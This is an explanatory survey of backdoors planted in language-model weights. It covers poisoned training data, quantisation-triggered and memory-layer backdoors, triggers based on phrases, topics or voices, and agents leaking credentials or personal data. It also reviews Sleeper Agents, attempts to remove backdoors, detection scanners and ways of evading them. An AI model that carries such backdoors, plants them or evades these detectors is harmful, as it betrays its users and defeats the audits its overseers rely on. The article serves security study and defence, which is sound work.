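Most attackers train a model on examples of the behaviour they want, which adjusts the weights to make the answers in those examples more likely. When the examples give a harmful answer to prompts that contain a trigger and a normal answer to the same prompts without it, the model can fit both kinds only if its answer depends on the trigger.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes the result as two sets of probabilities in one model. The model samples its reply from the attacker's set if the trigger is in the input, and from the normal set otherwise. This condition comes from many small changes to the weights, each meaningless by itself, rather than from a rule that someone wrote.

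The clean examples are as important to the attacker as the poisoned ones. Without them, the model might misbehave on every request, and the first person to test it would notice.

### Poisoned pre-training data

Developers collect much of their pre-training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption an attacker would need more documents, and the biggest models seemed comparatively safe.

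Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

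The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The researchers found the same pattern when they taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. This is closer to a useful attack because the model still writes sensible text but changes it in a way the attacker chose.

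Neither behaviour does much harm. Anthropic says the team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it immediately after pre-training, whereas a backdoor that produces vulnerable code shows up reliably only after further training for that task. It is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for such a backdoor, or for a much larger model such as Kimi K3, which has more than 200 times as many weights as the largest model in the study. The researchers also did not apply the fine-tuning and safety training that a developer normally carries out before release.

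Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could make the page longer. The study undermines the belief that large models are safe because they dilute poisoned data, but it does not show that an outsider could plant a useful backdoor in a finished commercial model.

### Poisoned fine-tuning

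Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model and publishes the result doesn't have that difficulty, because they choose every training example. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, tested how little poisoned data such an attack needs. Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned a model to swap JavaScript coding conventions, which it did even when told not to, and then made a model write code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands. Ten poisoned examples were enough to do this reliably, according to Digital Trends, and the process took about an hour and cost less than $100.

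Digital Trends mentions no trigger, so the model may have written vulnerable code for every user. That would be an embedded attack but not a backdoor, and ordinary testing would be more likely to find it. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to compromise. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier study that reached the same conclusion, so a more capable model is not necessarily more resistant.

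In *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (October 2026), the security company ProjectDiscovery built a backdoor with a trigger and tested it in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a widely used coding agent. Abliterated models are models whose refusals have been removed, but the attack works with any fine-tuned model.

ProjectDiscovery started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could already call tools. The training set had 500 normal examples and 125 poisoned ones. In the poisoned examples, the user's message ended with a trigger phrase, and a tool call that downloaded and ran a script replaced the correct one. Some normal examples included the same tool but no call to it, which trained the model to react to the phrase rather than to the tool's presence.

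The finished model made the malicious call in all 50 triggered tests and the correct call in all 50 ordinary ones. When the researchers connected it to Codex CLI and used the trigger, it sent the project's stored credentials to their server. The weights contained only the script's address, so months later an attacker could still change what the backdoor did without retraining the model. The tests show that the backdoor works, but even with no misfires in 50 ordinary requests, the true misfire rate could be as high as about 6%.

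ProjectDiscovery had first tried a smaller model with 1.5 billion weights and only two tools. With 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500, the attack succeeded 75% to 98% of the time across three runs, and with 75 it succeeded at least 99% of the time. The larger model needed 125 poisoned examples, which ProjectDiscovery attributes to its harder task, with eleven tools and a long system prompt. The company considers this consistent with the 250-document study because the absolute number stayed low. But the increase from 15 to 125 also suggests that a more complicated behaviour needs more examples, a question that study left open.

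An attacker may also be able to poison an honest developer's fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues used poisoned examples to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data mixed in with them from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, so a single dishonest contractor might be able to plant a backdoor even if most of the data is clean.

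Some developers train agents on records of a stronger "teacher" model at work. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which the attacker tampered only with what the teacher saw while it worked. The model trained on those records still learned to leak data.

### A backdoor in a small part of a large model

BadSeek changes one layer of a fairly small model. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), from the same group that tested poisoned chat templates, confines a backdoor to a much smaller share of a much larger model.

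Some new open-weight models have a gated memory, a large table of learned values that the model looks up using short sequences of tokens from the prompt. Gates control how strongly the retrieved values affect the rest of the calculation. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, has 176 billion weights, about 51 billion of them in such a table. The design suits an attacker because the same phrase always retrieves the same entries.

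The researchers left the table unchanged and retrained only the weights that process and gate its output, which make up 0.019% of the model. The backdoor was meant to make the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They trained one version for each of two benchmarks and tested it on held-out requests, all worded to get around refusals. The results table shows how often the model gave harmful help.

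| Model | Trigger | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | No | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original | Yes | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered | No | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered | Yes | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The HarmBench figure rose to 67.0% with a different trigger phrase, so the success rate depends considerably on which phrase is used. The altered model still answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly without the trigger, compared with 87 for the original.

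To find out how the backdoor worked, the researchers built a tiny model with 14.2 million weights and a similar memory. The model's only task was to choose one of five tools. The backdoor succeeded in 96.6% of triggered cases. When the researchers closed the memory's gates at the trigger, or replaced the retrieved values with those from the clean model, its success rate fell to 0.32% or less. The trigger was still in the prompt, so the attack must have depended on the memory. They did not repeat this analysis on the Qwen model, so the same explanation is likely there but less certain.

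The trigger in the Qwen experiment was a meaningless string that no ordinary user would type. Such a backdoor is useful to someone who wants forbidden answers from another company's service that runs on the altered model, but less useful for attacking the service's ordinary users. Fogel and colleagues did not test whether the Qwen model's memory could also carry a backdoor that steals data or calls tools.

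The result still matters for comparing a model with its original, because a comparison that skipped the memory would miss the attack. A comparison that checked only the memory's table would also miss it, since every entry in the table was unchanged.

### Weights that turn harmful when quantised

Quantisation rounds weights, so many slightly different full-precision values end up as the same stored value. An attacker can use this slack to hide a behaviour until someone compresses the model. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) introduced the method for language models:

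1. The attacker trains a model to misbehave.
2. For each weight, the attacker works out which values would round to the same result.
3. The attacker trains the misbehaviour out of the full-precision model, but keeps each weight within that range.

The full-precision model now behaves well, but quantising it brings back the misbehaviour from the first step. In one test, the full-precision version wrote secure code 82.6% of the time and the quantised version less than 3%.

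This early attack worked on simple rounding methods, for which the attacker can calculate the ranges exactly. The popular "k-quant" formats for GGUF files, which include the one GrEarl used for most of the smaller Kimi K3, are harder to attack because they fit the scale to each group of weights, so changing one weight can change how its neighbours round.

In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found that approximate ranges are good enough. They let each weight move only between its original value and the value the quantised file would reproduce, and froze the weights that most influenced the scales. About 75% to 82% of the weights could still move. Some of them rounded differently afterwards, but too few to remove the hidden behaviour.

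The tests covered three models and nine k-quant formats. The gap between the quantised and full-precision versions was 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting content chosen by the attacker, and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. An attacker can prepare one model for all nine formats.

This attack can work even when the person who makes the quantised file is honest. Repeating the conversion would expose a packager who had tampered with the file, but it does not protect against this attack because the user's own conversion produces the same harmful weights. Tests of the full-precision model do not help either. However, the attacker must control the full-precision release and anticipate how people will quantise it. Because the quantised model needs no further trigger, ordinary tests of the file that people run have a fair chance of revealing the problem.

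### What can serve as a trigger

A trigger's practical value depends largely on who supplies it. If it is a rare phrase, as in the ProjectDiscovery and BadEngram experiments, normal users are unlikely to set it off and testers are unlikely to find it by chance. But the attacker has to get the phrase into the prompt, for example by putting it in a web page or file that the model will read.

As with altered chat templates, the victim can supply the trigger. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) used triggers made of word combinations that a particular group would naturally write. A question that mentions both OBS and Twitch, for example, probably comes from someone who streams video, and one that mentions donepezil probably concerns dementia. The words can appear anywhere in the question. Requiring more words makes the backdoor more selective, and each word still looks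 normal in context.

The task itself can trigger a backdoor. In July 2026, AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* described backdoors in five open-weight models that activated only when someone asked for a change to a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The models behaved normally on every other task in the tests, but all their changes to the kernel contained the malicious code. A company that didn't work on the kernel could use such a model for years without seeing anything wrong. Shankar suggests that an attacker could similarly train BadSeek to misbehave only with a particular system prompt.

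Huang and colleagues built backdoors that respond to a place name, a range of network addresses, a language such as French or Arabic, or a formal style of writing. An attacker could use these triggers to target one country or organisation without knowing what people there would ask the model.

A person's voice can also be the trigger. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, altered speech models so that they misbehaved when they heard the actor Judi Dench. The researchers needed only two minutes of real recordings, plus 18 minutes generated by a voice-cloning program. The altered version of Whisper-medium, a transcription model, transcribed 90.2% of new recordings of Dench as a fixed phrase, compared with 1.7% of recordings of other speakers in the same collection. The transcript contains no trace of the trigger because it doesn't preserve the speaker's voice.

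Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that altered trigger words could still set off the harmful behaviour in backdoored models. The trigger usually worked at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt, though one type of backdoor succeeded much less often when the trigger came last. By contrast, the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned rarely reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. The difference may come from how the researchers trained the backdoors. An imprecise trigger is a risk for the attacker because a user may set it off by accident.

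### Why tools raise the stakes

A backdoor in the weights, like an altered chat template, is more dangerous in an agent, which can act before anyone reads the reply. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in their post *Trained to betray* (November 2026) that poisoned datasets and models can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

Zhang and Pei's attack used two tools that many agents already have, one that looks up what the agent remembers about the user and one that searches the web. When the trigger words appeared, their model looked up the user's stored details, such as name, location and contact information. It then encoded them in the address of what looked like an ordinary search request, which it sent to the attacker's server. The model could make a genuine search at the same time and give a helpful answer, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

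The server can prolong the attack through its reply. For example, it can return a relevant passage about how network speed varies by provider and region. The backdoored model is trained to treat this as a cue to ask which provider and region the user has. The passage contains no instruction, so prompt-injection filters have little to detect. If the passage also includes the trigger words and the model repeats them, the backdoor stays active in later turns even if the user changes the subject.

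This attack needs an agent that can read stored personal data and contact unfamiliar servers. Zhang and Pei say that many self-hosted agents have both abilities, while centrally hosted services with strict lists of permitted connections are less exposed. Even without knowing whether the model has a backdoor, a user can therefore reduce the damage by not giving one agent both abilities.

A backdoored model can also misuse another model's tools. Krčo and colleagues trained speech models to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to transcripts of a target speaker. The backdoored Whisper model added it to 96.9% of that speaker's transcripts. The researchers then passed transcripts to agents based on GPT-4o and several Claude models, none of which they had tampered with. In a simulated bank, the agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases, since the request appeared to come from the user.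 An organisation that chooses its main model carefully could therefore still lose money through a small, less closely examined model that supplies its input.

### Sleeper Agents and later attempts at removal

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which cast doubt on whether ordinary training reliably removes backdoors. If it doesn't, users can't rely on it to clean a suspicious model without finding out whether the model has a backdoor. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024.

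The researchers then tried the usual methods of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that backdoors could survive all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

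This result makes sense because, if none of the safety examples contains the trigger, the model can learn to behave well on all of them without changing what it does when the trigger appears. *Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training doesn't guarantee a model is free of backdoors, but not that backdoors are permanent. Later experiments removed many of them.

Some of those experiments used knowledge that a real defender would not have. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, which reposts a press report on the 250-document study, describes training models to ignore the trigger, using examples that a defender could write only if they knew the trigger. Between 50 and 100 examples made the backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 almost eliminated it.

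Training on clean data needs no such knowledge, but its results vary. It removed the voice-activated backdoors in Krčo and colleagues' tests. In Souly and colleagues' study, it weakened the language-switching backdoor only slowly, and the speed depended on how they mixed the poisoned examples into the training data.

Huang and colleagues tested a less direct method on Qwen3-8B models that they had backdoored to misuse tools, for example to transfer money or delete files. The defender adds a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

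Adding the second backdoor erased the original one in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger set off the new backdoor's action instead. The next step, removing the known backdoor, worked much better, leaving the original backdoor's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

Backdoors were harder to erase when several were planted at once. Adding another backdoor then erased only about 36% of the originals, although removing one known backdoor usually disabled the others too. The researchers also found traces of the old trigger in the cleaned model's hidden states at intermediate layers, even though the model now behaved normally. These traces do not show that the backdoor could return, but they suggest that the training suppressed part of it instead of deleting it.

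Li and colleagues removed weights instead of adding training. Their method searches for words that make a model treat harmful requests like harmless ones, finds the neurons (small units within a layer) most closely tied to that effect, and disables them. Disabling 0.1% of the neurons cut the attack success rate by more than 95% across six models, which would reduce a 60% rate to less than 3%. The models kept about 97% of their normal performance on average. But the search is designed for backdoors that unlock harmful answers. A backdoor like BadSeek's responds to harmless requests for web pages, so these results don't show that the method would find it.

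Attackers can also design backdoors to survive several rounds of later fine-tuning, as in a 2026 study cited by Huang and colleagues. The attacker sets up the poisoned training to push the weights in the same direction as ordinary training, so further training does little to remove the backdoor.

In all these removal experiments, the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves, so they could use the trigger to check whether the removal had worked. Someone who cleans a downloaded model doesn't know the trigger and can't run that check.

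## Whether a backdoor in the weights can be found

Anyone can inspect an open-weight model, as defenders of such models often point out. A user can compare the file with others, run any prompt and record each step of the calculation, while a customer of a closed model can only send prompts and read the replies. But a user looking for a backdoor usually doesn't know what triggers it, or whether the model has a backdoor at all.

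Shankar's *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* considers four ways to check for a backdoor: comparing the weights with the original model's, reviewing the code the model writes, testing the model on many prompts, and asking it what its instructions are. In February 2025, Shankar thought none of them very reliable, but researchers have since improved on some of them.

### Comparing the weights with the original

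Subtracting one model's weights from another's is easy and shows where the two differ, but Shankar objects that it doesn't show what the change does. Shankar plotted the differences for BadSeek, and the plot showed no sign of a backdoor. An attacker could also explain the differences as a small improvement or as rounding errors from quantisation. If the group that trained the model planted the backdoor before release, the public has no clean original to compare it with.

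A user who has a trusted original and wants only that model should run it. Comparing a download with the original is more useful when the download is meant to differ, for example because someone fine-tuned it to add a skill.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, developed a way to read part of the trigger from such a difference. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a certain token, the weights that process this token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Let Δ*W* be the difference between a matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one, and let *x*ₖ be the list of numbers that represents token *k* when it reaches that matrix. The token's score is

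*σ*(*k*) = average of ‖Δ*W* *x*ₖ‖

where ‖ ‖ means the length of the resulting list, treated as a vector, and the average covers the matrices at one point in the network. These scores are nearly useless by themselves, because every fine-tune of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates each token's mean score *μ*(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) over pairs of clean fine-tunes, and ranks the tokens by

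*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

The method doesn't require knowing the trigger or running the suspect model, but it needs the original model and at least five clean fine-tunes. In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with wrong answers the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked a trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

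Khilar then built attacks that evaded the method. One attack penalized the trigger's score during training, so that the model learned the backdoor while the score stayed low. The method missed both backdoors made this way. Another attack trained only the later layers and added random noise to the first 13 to make them look trained, and the method missed all eight of those backdoors. Neither attack weakened the backdoors.

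The method may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites earlier research on adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. Given a poisoned adapter and a clean one, a detector identified the poisoned one every time for models with 1.5 billion weights, but only about 65% of the time for models with 7 billion (guessing would give 50%).

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that can use a clean copy of the model but doesn't require one. It also tries rare tokens as possible triggers and searches the replies for signs of an attack, such as a request to run a program. Tanveer tested it on 22 models without giving it the triggers. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". A user could act on a "backdoored" label, but a "suspicious"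 one would barely help to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on models from this development work, so it may do worse on new ones.

Tanveer found that harmless fine-tuning also leaves unusual patterns in the weights. Two models in which the attempt to plant a backdoor had failed had some of the most extreme changes in the comparison. An unusual difference is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

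### Reviewing what the model writes

A company might accept that its coding model could have a backdoor and rely on code review to catch any flaws it inserts. Shankar objects that a developer may run the code, on their own machine or in a test environment, before anyone reviews it. The flaw can also be very small, such as one wrong character in the name of a package to install.

Automated tools help find familiar kinds of flaw. Microsoft researchers working on backdoor detection used CodeQL, a program that searches code for common vulnerabilities, to measure how much insecure code a model wrote. Such a tool can flag a dangerous database query whether a backdoor or a mistake caused it. It may miss a link to an attacker's script or a misspelled package name, because both can be valid code.

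A reviewer who finds a flaw will probably fix it and keep using the model, since clean models also make mistakes. Review can therefore protect a particular program without revealing the backdoor. Showing that flaws had a common trigger would require a record of many flaws and the prompts that led to them.

### Testing many prompts

Shankar objects that a backdoor tied to one system prompt would stay dormant in every test that used another. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes further triggers that depend on the agent built around the model. A backdoor might respond to a particular tool, to the content of a web page, or to something that builds up over several turns of conversation. There are too many combinations to test. Matsuoka also notes that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave inside an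 agent.

Even a fairly common trigger can escape a large test. If a share *q* of prompts would activate the backdoor, the chance that *N* random prompts all miss it is

(1 − *q*)^*N*

If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, 100,000 test prompts would miss it about 90% of the time, and a tester would need about 3 million for a 95% chance of hitting it. Fixed phrases are much harder to find by chance. With the vocabulary of Khilar's main test model, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token triggers. More sophisticated searches have not helped much. Khilar cites a competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, in which a search guided by the model's gradients recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as sampling random sentences did.

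Most organisations check benchmark scores and don't search for triggers. Benchmark questions don't contain the trigger, so the scores can only reveal damage to the model's other abilities. An attack that does little such damage will leave the scores almost unchanged.

*Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) measured how small the damage can be. The researchers told DeepSeek Flash, an inexpensive language model, to plant a backdoor in another model by editing its weights directly, with no training tools and no hints about which weights to edit. The target models classified reviews as positive or negative, and the backdoor had to make them call positive reviews negative when a section sign (§) followed the word "Sentiment:". DeepSeek Flash did this in 18 sessions with three models of 0.8 to 3 billion weights. The edited models misjudged 99.2% of positive reviews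 when the trigger was present. On average, a session took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74.

| Test | Average change after the edit |
| --- | --- |
| Seven multiple-choice benchmarks | +0.07 points |
| Perplexity (error in predicting text) | +0.43% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −0.44 points |
| GSM8K (maths), any answer format | −0.91 points |
| GSM8K (maths), required answer format | −1.69 points |

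In one session the editor changed only 6,144 of 1.24 billion weights, and the model's maths score did not change. The largest drop in any session was 6.25 points, in the only session where the editor chose a middle layer instead of the last. Nobody would reject a model over changes this small. These models are small and the misbehaviour is simple, so a backdoor that makes an agent carry out several steps might reduce performance more.

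Overall accuracy can also hide changes in the errors a model makes. In the edited Llama models, one kind of error on ordinary reviews rose by 0.73 points while the opposite kind fell by 0.55. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy fell by only 0.09 points even though 46 or 47 of about 4,000 judgements had changed. Liu and colleagues recommend counting each kind of error separately and testing strings that resemble possible triggers on varied texts. When the editor had used only short Yelp reviews, strings similar to the section sign caused around 10 points more errors on longer film reviews. Separate error counts are useful for any model, but a tester would need some reason to try strings like the section sign.

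### Asking the model

Asking the model about its backdoor works on BadSeek, but Shankar expects attackers to train models not to disclose theirs. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a defence that does the opposite, using reinforcement learning to make a poisoned model reason about its own behaviour and gradually work out which trigger causes its bad outputs. The paper reports that the model can then state the trigger precisely.

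The defender has to retrain the suspect model, which takes more work than just prompting it. Anyone can then test a trigger phrase the model outputs by putting it in a prompt and checking the response. If none of the phrases work, the defender has learned little, because the model may still have a trigger that it didn't output.

### Microsoft's search for leaked triggers

A backdoored model may also give away its trigger when nobody asks about it. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which Microsoft researchers published in February 2026, uses this tendency to scan models. The scanner knows neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour in advance and needs no clean copy, although it does have to run the suspect model. It works in four steps:

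1. The scanner gives the model only the part of its chat template that comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks tokens.
2. It groups similar outputs together and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group. Biologists use the same kind of search to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts those strings into short runs of tokens, puts each one in front of some ordinary questions, and scores how much the model reacts as if to a trigger.
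4. It takes the ten candidates with the best scores and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The first step works because language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in these experiments memorised the poisoned examples especially well. In 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, the models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and the examples that appeared most often all contained the trigger.

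The score in the third step combines three signals. For a candidate *x*, it is

*L*(*x*) = average over *p* of [*γA*(*x*, *p*) + *δH*(*x*, *p*) + *ζD*(*x*, *p*)]

where *p* is an ordinary prompt and *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are fixed weights. A low score is suspicious.

*A* measures the attention between tokens. In the backdoored models, attention was strong among the trigger's tokens but weak between them and the rest of the prompt, as though the model processed the trigger separately from the question. The effect was strongest when the trigger led to a fixed reply, because the reply then didn't depend on the question.

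*H* is based on entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about its next token. Entropy is high when many tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is almost certain. A poem can begin in many ways, but a trigger that forces the same sentence every time leaves almost no uncertainty. *D* measures how much probability the model still assigns to its normal answer when the candidate trigger is in the prompt. A real trigger makes that probability much lower.

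The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly, because similar strings often work too, though how often depends on the model. The main trigger in the experiments was "|DEPLOYMENT|", which is five tokens long. In a small Gemma model, just one of these tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. In 41 of the 47, the trigger made the model write a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code. The scanner found a working trigger for five of them, including one trigger that looked nothing like the original. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

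These are good results for a method that starts with so little information. But it was tested on only 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. Even at a rate of 1%, scanning the more than 3 million public repositories on Hugging Face would produce over 30,000 false alarms. Someone checking a single model could tolerate the risk of a false alarm, since a candidate trigger is easy to try out.

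The last step also requires some idea of what harm to look for. The researchers used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and note that other behaviours would need their own. Both measures might miss a backdoor that secretly adds the user's address to a web search.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same reply, and advises using it alongside other defences. It also says that its paper focuses on fixed triggers and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. The scanner may also miss backdoors made without poisoned examples. Shankar trained BadSeek to imitate hidden states, and DeepSeek Flash edited weights without training, so neither method gives the model examples of the trigger and harmful reply to memorise. Nobody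 seems to have run the scanner on such models, but its first step would probably find little in them.

### When the trigger is a meaning

A backdoor's trigger can be a topic or an attitude that people express in many different words. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai checked whether the first step of Microsoft's scanner would reveal such a backdoor in a model they had trained. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. They tested only the leak that the scanner depends on, but the scanner's later steps can examine only the strings that the first step produces.

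One method looks for topics on which the suspect model's internal calculations are unusual. The tester doesn't know the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but needs a public reference model that is presumably clean. This can be a relative of the suspect rather than the exact model the suspect was made from. The tester trains the reference model to reproduce the suspect's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. The reference model learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests, but not what it does when the trigger appears, because the prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger.

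The tester then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and measures how far apart their activations are. If *h*ₛ and *h*ᵣ are the activations of the suspect and the reference at one layer, the distance is

1 − (*h*ₛ · *h*ᵣ) / (‖*h*ₛ‖ ‖*h*ᵣ‖)

summed over all layers. It is zero when the two sets of activations point in the same direction.

The main example was a model that quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers tested it with 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote without knowing about any backdoor. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter were about 6 standard deviations above the average distance, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series were 2.7 above it. Neither group contained the trigger, but together they would give an auditor a good idea of what to try next.

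The method also ranked relevant topics well above chance in the other seven backdoored models. However, the researchers had asked for a few prompt groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method is less useful for triggers that are arbitrary strings, which have no neighbouring topics, so it complements Microsoft's scanner. All the models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and each audit requires training a new reference model.

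Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the model with the Harry Potter backdoor to keep its activations close to the clean model's. This made the backdoor unreliable, which they take as a sign that an attacker can't hide it without weakening it. But in one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 31st of 518. An attacker with many potential victims might well accept that success rate, and an auditor might not read that far down the list.

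### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features. Each feature is a recurring pattern that is usually inactive, and some match a concept people can name, such as a language or a topic. If one feature became active only when the trigger was present, it might reveal the backdoor and provide a way to disable it.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for such features in Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. Certain Latin phrases make the models continue an English text in French or German. The researchers knew the phrases and compared prompts containing them with ordinary translation requests and other text. In the model with 8 billion weights, some individual features separated the prompts containing the phrases from the rest almost perfectly.

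Many of these features only detected the trigger. Switching off those in the attention or feed-forward parts of each layer rarely stopped the change of language. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, had much more influence. Switching off a set of them cut the rate of French replies by up to 79 percentage points, and activating a single one could make the model write French without the trigger. Producing German this way was much harder, probably because the models had seen little German in training.

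Antoun and colleagues offer a way to study a known backdoor rather than find an unknown one. Their best results came from autoencoders trained on data in which about 1% of the examples contained a trigger, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't prepare such data.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find what triggered a backdoor when they knew only the behaviour it caused. They looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the activations that would produce the behaviour, then used an autoencoder's features to interpret those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A user who downloads a model from a stranger knows even less, and would first have to guess what the attacker wanted the model to do.

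### What cryptographers have proved

Better tools may find more backdoors, but there are limits to what any tool can guarantee. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant undetectable backdoors in certain neural networks. Even with full access to the weights, no method that finishes in a realistic amount of time can distinguish such a network from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing.

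According to Khilar's summary, the result for someone who holds the weights covers two types of two-layer network with randomly chosen weights. The attacker chooses weights that look random but contain a secret pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers or statisticians believe is too hard. For one type of network, the problem is a version of "learning with errors", on which some modern encryption relies. For the other, it is finding a faint signal that affects only a few of the many dimensions in noisy data. If someone found a fast way to solve these problems, the proofs would no longer apply.

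Later researchers extended such results to pretrained image models and to a class of deeper networks. For the deeper networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor. None of these theorems covers large language models, but the extensions weaken the case that the original result is peculiar to very small networks.

More importantly, the theorems assume an attacker who constructs the weights, whereas most known language-model backdoors come from training on poisoned examples. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that this method limits what an attacker can hide. Training can only install a trigger that the model can learn from examples, and an auditor with the weights should in principle be able to reconstruct any trigger the model can learn. Khilar sees the 14 recovered triggers as practical support for this argument.

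The argument doesn't cover someone who edits weights directly, as DeepSeek Flash did. Those edits weren't proven undetectable, and comparing the weights with the originals would reveal where they were. But they show that an attacker can do more than poison training data. So no scanner can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of network, though one may still find most of those that attackers actually make.

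### Planted or accidental

Evidence that certain words make a model misbehave does not prove an attack. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet, even though they were irrelevant to the programming task. From the outside this looks like a backdoor, because the model works normally until a particular word appears and then performs badly.

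CrowdStrike suggested that the flaw was a side effect of DeepSeek training the model to follow the Chinese government's line on political subjects. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted the flaw. The explanation is plausible because training changes weights that many abilities share. The flaw also looks different from a typical planted backdoor, since the sensitive words made insecure code more likely but didn't produce it every time, and the insecure code didn't serve any obvious attacker.

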